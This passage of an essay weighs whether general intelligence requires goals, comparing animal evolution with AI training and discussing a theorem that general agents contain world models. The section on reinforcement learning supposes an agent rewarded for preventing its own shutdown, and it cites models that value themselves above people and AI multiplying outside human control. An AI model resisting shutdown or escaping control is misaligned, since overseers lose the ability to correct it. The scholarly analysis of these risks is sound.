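| Heylighen | No, but it requires values that pick out what is relevant | Not language models |

Drexler follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in treating intelligence and goals as independent, so a system can be highly intelligent without having goals of its own. Heylighen thinks real intelligence can't be separated from goals in this way, because a problem solver faces far too many possibilities to consider them all. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in 30^60 ways (about 4 × 10^88), more than any computer could examine. Outside chess, the possibilities are unlimited. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly everything, and it needs values to decide what is relevant. Language models learned such values from human writing, along with facts.

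Chess programs are evidence against Heylighen's further inference that an AI with one overriding goal could not be very intelligent. They concentrate on promising sequences of moves rather than examining every one, and they work towards a single fixed outcome better than any person can. A problem-solver does need some way to pick out what is relevant, but one goal can provide it, at least in a game. For the coupling claim, Heylighen's argument shows at most that a problem-solver needs preferences about what to consider next, which is much less than wanting an outcome.

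Jaeger's argument conflates where a goal comes from with how an agent pursues it. Rats don't choose to be hungry, but they pass the devaluation test. Jaeger also says that bacteria have their own goals, although swimming towards food requires only goal-oriented behaviour. So even if algorithms can't set their own goals, they might still be flexible and persistent in pursuing the goals they are given, which is the kind of pursuit the coupling claim is about.

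Jaeger also argues that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or badly defined problems. The new theorems of 2026 don't refute this, because Jaeger counts long mathematical proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms excel. Ordinary chatbot conversations are harder to reconcile with this claim, since people often ask vague questions and get useful answers. According to Heylighen, this happens because the models have learned from billions of texts what people usually find relevant in a given context. If this is right, a system can deal with ambiguity without being alive.

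### Goals that training could put back

The contrast with natural selection is sharpest when a model only predicts text. It becomes weaker when developers use reinforcement learning on long tasks.

Suppose that in one training run out of 20, a program the agent depends on crashes before the task is finished. If agents otherwise always succeed, one that restarts the program will complete every run and one that stops will complete 95 per cent, so training favours the agent that restarts it. The calculation is the same if the interruption is a person shutting the agent down, and the agent can prevent it without penalty. Training could therefore reward an agent for keeping itself running until it has finished, even though survival is not part of the training objective.

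Drexler allows for cases like this and calls them contingent agency, meaning goal pursuit that comes from particular choices about training and design. He adds that reward in reinforcement learning only changes a system's parameters, so training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. This is a good reason not to expect the goal to outlast the task, but it is less reassuring when the task has no clear end. An agent assigned to keep a company's computers running for a year would have something very like a standing goal for that year.

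Models could also pick up human goals, such as staying alive and gaining power, from their training text. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel and argues that goals learned this way depend on context and are easier to change than an animal's drives. For example, a model might plead not to be switched off in a story about a rogue AI but show no such concern when asked for a recipe, whereas a rat's hunger persists when its surroundings change.

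Heylighen is more optimistic about the text, arguing that authors usually write what their readers find morally acceptable and seldom describe criminal plans. But crime novels and history books contain plenty of them. Minai also cites a study by Mazeika and colleagues reporting that language models' values became more coherent as the models grew larger, and that some models valued themselves above people. If this also holds for current models, their values may be more stable than Drexler's account suggests.

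If an AI model copied its goals from people, it would be poor evidence that general intelligence needs flexible goal pursuit. A model that acquired both problem-solving and persistence from human writing would not be an independent case, just as a species that inherited both from an ancestor would not be.

### When breeding would turn into natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. People decide which systems to keep and develop further, and they mostly prefer helpful and obedient ones, so selection need not produce selfishness.

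The comparison is weaker evidence about whether AI will pursue goals at all. Breeders have made dogs docile, but a dog still gets hungry and goes after food, as its wild ancestors did. Domestication shows that people can change what an animal pursues, but no breeder has produced an animal that pursues nothing. AI developers may not need to remove any drives, because a new network starts with none.

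*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The three worry that the human control in breeder scenarios may not last.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for computer memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved without anyone selecting for them. If AI systems multiplied like this outside human control, they would meet the main condition that tied animals' goals to survival, and the animal evidence would apply to them much more directly.

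Researchers disagree about how close current methods come to the ecosystem scenario. In a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents write new versions of themselves, which Müller and colleagues see as a step towards it. Boudry replies that people still select the agents, as breeders do, because the agents have to do well on coding tests that people chose.

Müller and colleagues also object that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect how easily people can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity. Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is a weak answer to the coupling claim, because a chess computer solves only one kind of problem. The language models that prove theorems from a single prompt are a better example, since they can also do many other things.

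Boudry says that a desire for self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out two routes that Drexler acknowledges, long training tasks and human text. Thousands of generations also might not take long. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that evolving AI could pass on improvements it had acquired and even design new ones, without waiting for random mutations.

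### A model of the world without a goal

The arguments so far have depended on how a system came about. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent, whether evolved or trained, must contain a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

A model here is a set of estimates of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The theorem assumes that the number of situations is finite, that the agent can always tell which one it is in, that it can get from any situation to any other, and that the probabilities don't change. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

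In the proof, the agent's choices reveal what it has learned. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 70 per cent of the time, and a researcher wants to find this figure just by watching a competent agent.

1. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can step left and then have the door open at most k times in 10 pushes, or step right and then have the door open more than k times.
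2. If k is 6, stepping left can succeed 35 per cent of the time and stepping right 65 per cent, so the agent should step right. If k is 7, the figures are 62 per cent for left and 38 per cent for right, so it should step left.
3. The researcher tries different values of k and sees where the agent switches. A switch between 6 and 7 suggests that the door opens roughly 70 per cent of the time.

The researcher can extract this information only because the agent's way of choosing already contains it. The resulting estimate, P̂, has a limited error:

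|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can achieve goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals involve only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

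*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. This makes the theorem more relevant to animals, which seldom see everything that matters. It still doesn't apply to an animal that can achieve only one goal. Lind's simulated ravens, for example, learned to take a stone for later use without any model of what the stone would do.

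The theorem shows that achieving many goals requires a model. The coupling claim needs something closer to the converse, that a system with a good enough model must have goals, and this doesn't follow from the theorem. A person who knows that a door opens 70 per cent of the time when pushed will push it if they want it open and leave it alone if they want it shut. The same knowledge is compatible with either goal, or with no goal that involves the door. Richens and colleagues make the general point when they describe planning as working out what to do from a model and a goal together. They also describe proposed passive oracles, systems that answer questions without acting, as essentially world models.

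A small experiment by Richens and colleagues counts against one possible reply from supporters of the coupling claim, that a system can't acquire a good model without pursuing goals. They trained an agent in a simulated environment with 20 situations and 5 possible actions, using only a record of what happened when actions were chosen at random. The agent learned to achieve many goals of several steps. It failed completely at some others, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from its choices.

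Random actions can cover 20 situations but would cover very little of the real world. Language models avoid this problem by learning from what people have written. Those people often had goals when they explored the world, so goal pursuit may have been necessary to gather the knowledge but not to use it.

The agent in the theorem also receives each goal from outside and needs no goal of its own once it has finished. This resembles Drexler's responsive agency. But the agent must pursue the goal it receives over many steps, so it is not an example of broad ability without any goal pursuit.

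### When an animal finding would apply to AI

Hyenas that tried more kinds of action on a steel box were more likely to open it. Suppose we infer from this that an AI agent can solve new problems only if it changes its methods after failing. That inference would be sound if it met the following conditions, but it currently meets only some of them.

1. **The finding is reliable in animals.** The evidence is mixed, because few hyenas opened the box and the study of Darwin's finches found no link between switching techniques and innovation.
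2. **Training rewards the same thing.** A hyena gets the meat only if it opens the box. Reinforcement learning is often similar, but text prediction isn't.
3. **The AI faces the same constraints.** A hyena has to vary its own actions, but a program that reruns a model can supply the variation for it.
4. **The AI has no easier solution.** A model that has learned from text how bolts work might choose the right action first time. The finding applies only to problems that the model's existing knowledge doesn't solve.
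5. **The AI is not just imitating people.** Human writing contains many accounts of people who failed and tried something else. If a model copies this pattern, its behaviour doesn't show that the pressure that acted on hyenas also acted on it.
6. **The conclusion stays within the evidence.** The hyenas support a prediction about what an agent will do while it works on a task. They don't show that it will have goals afterwards, or that the same pattern will hold at human-level generality.
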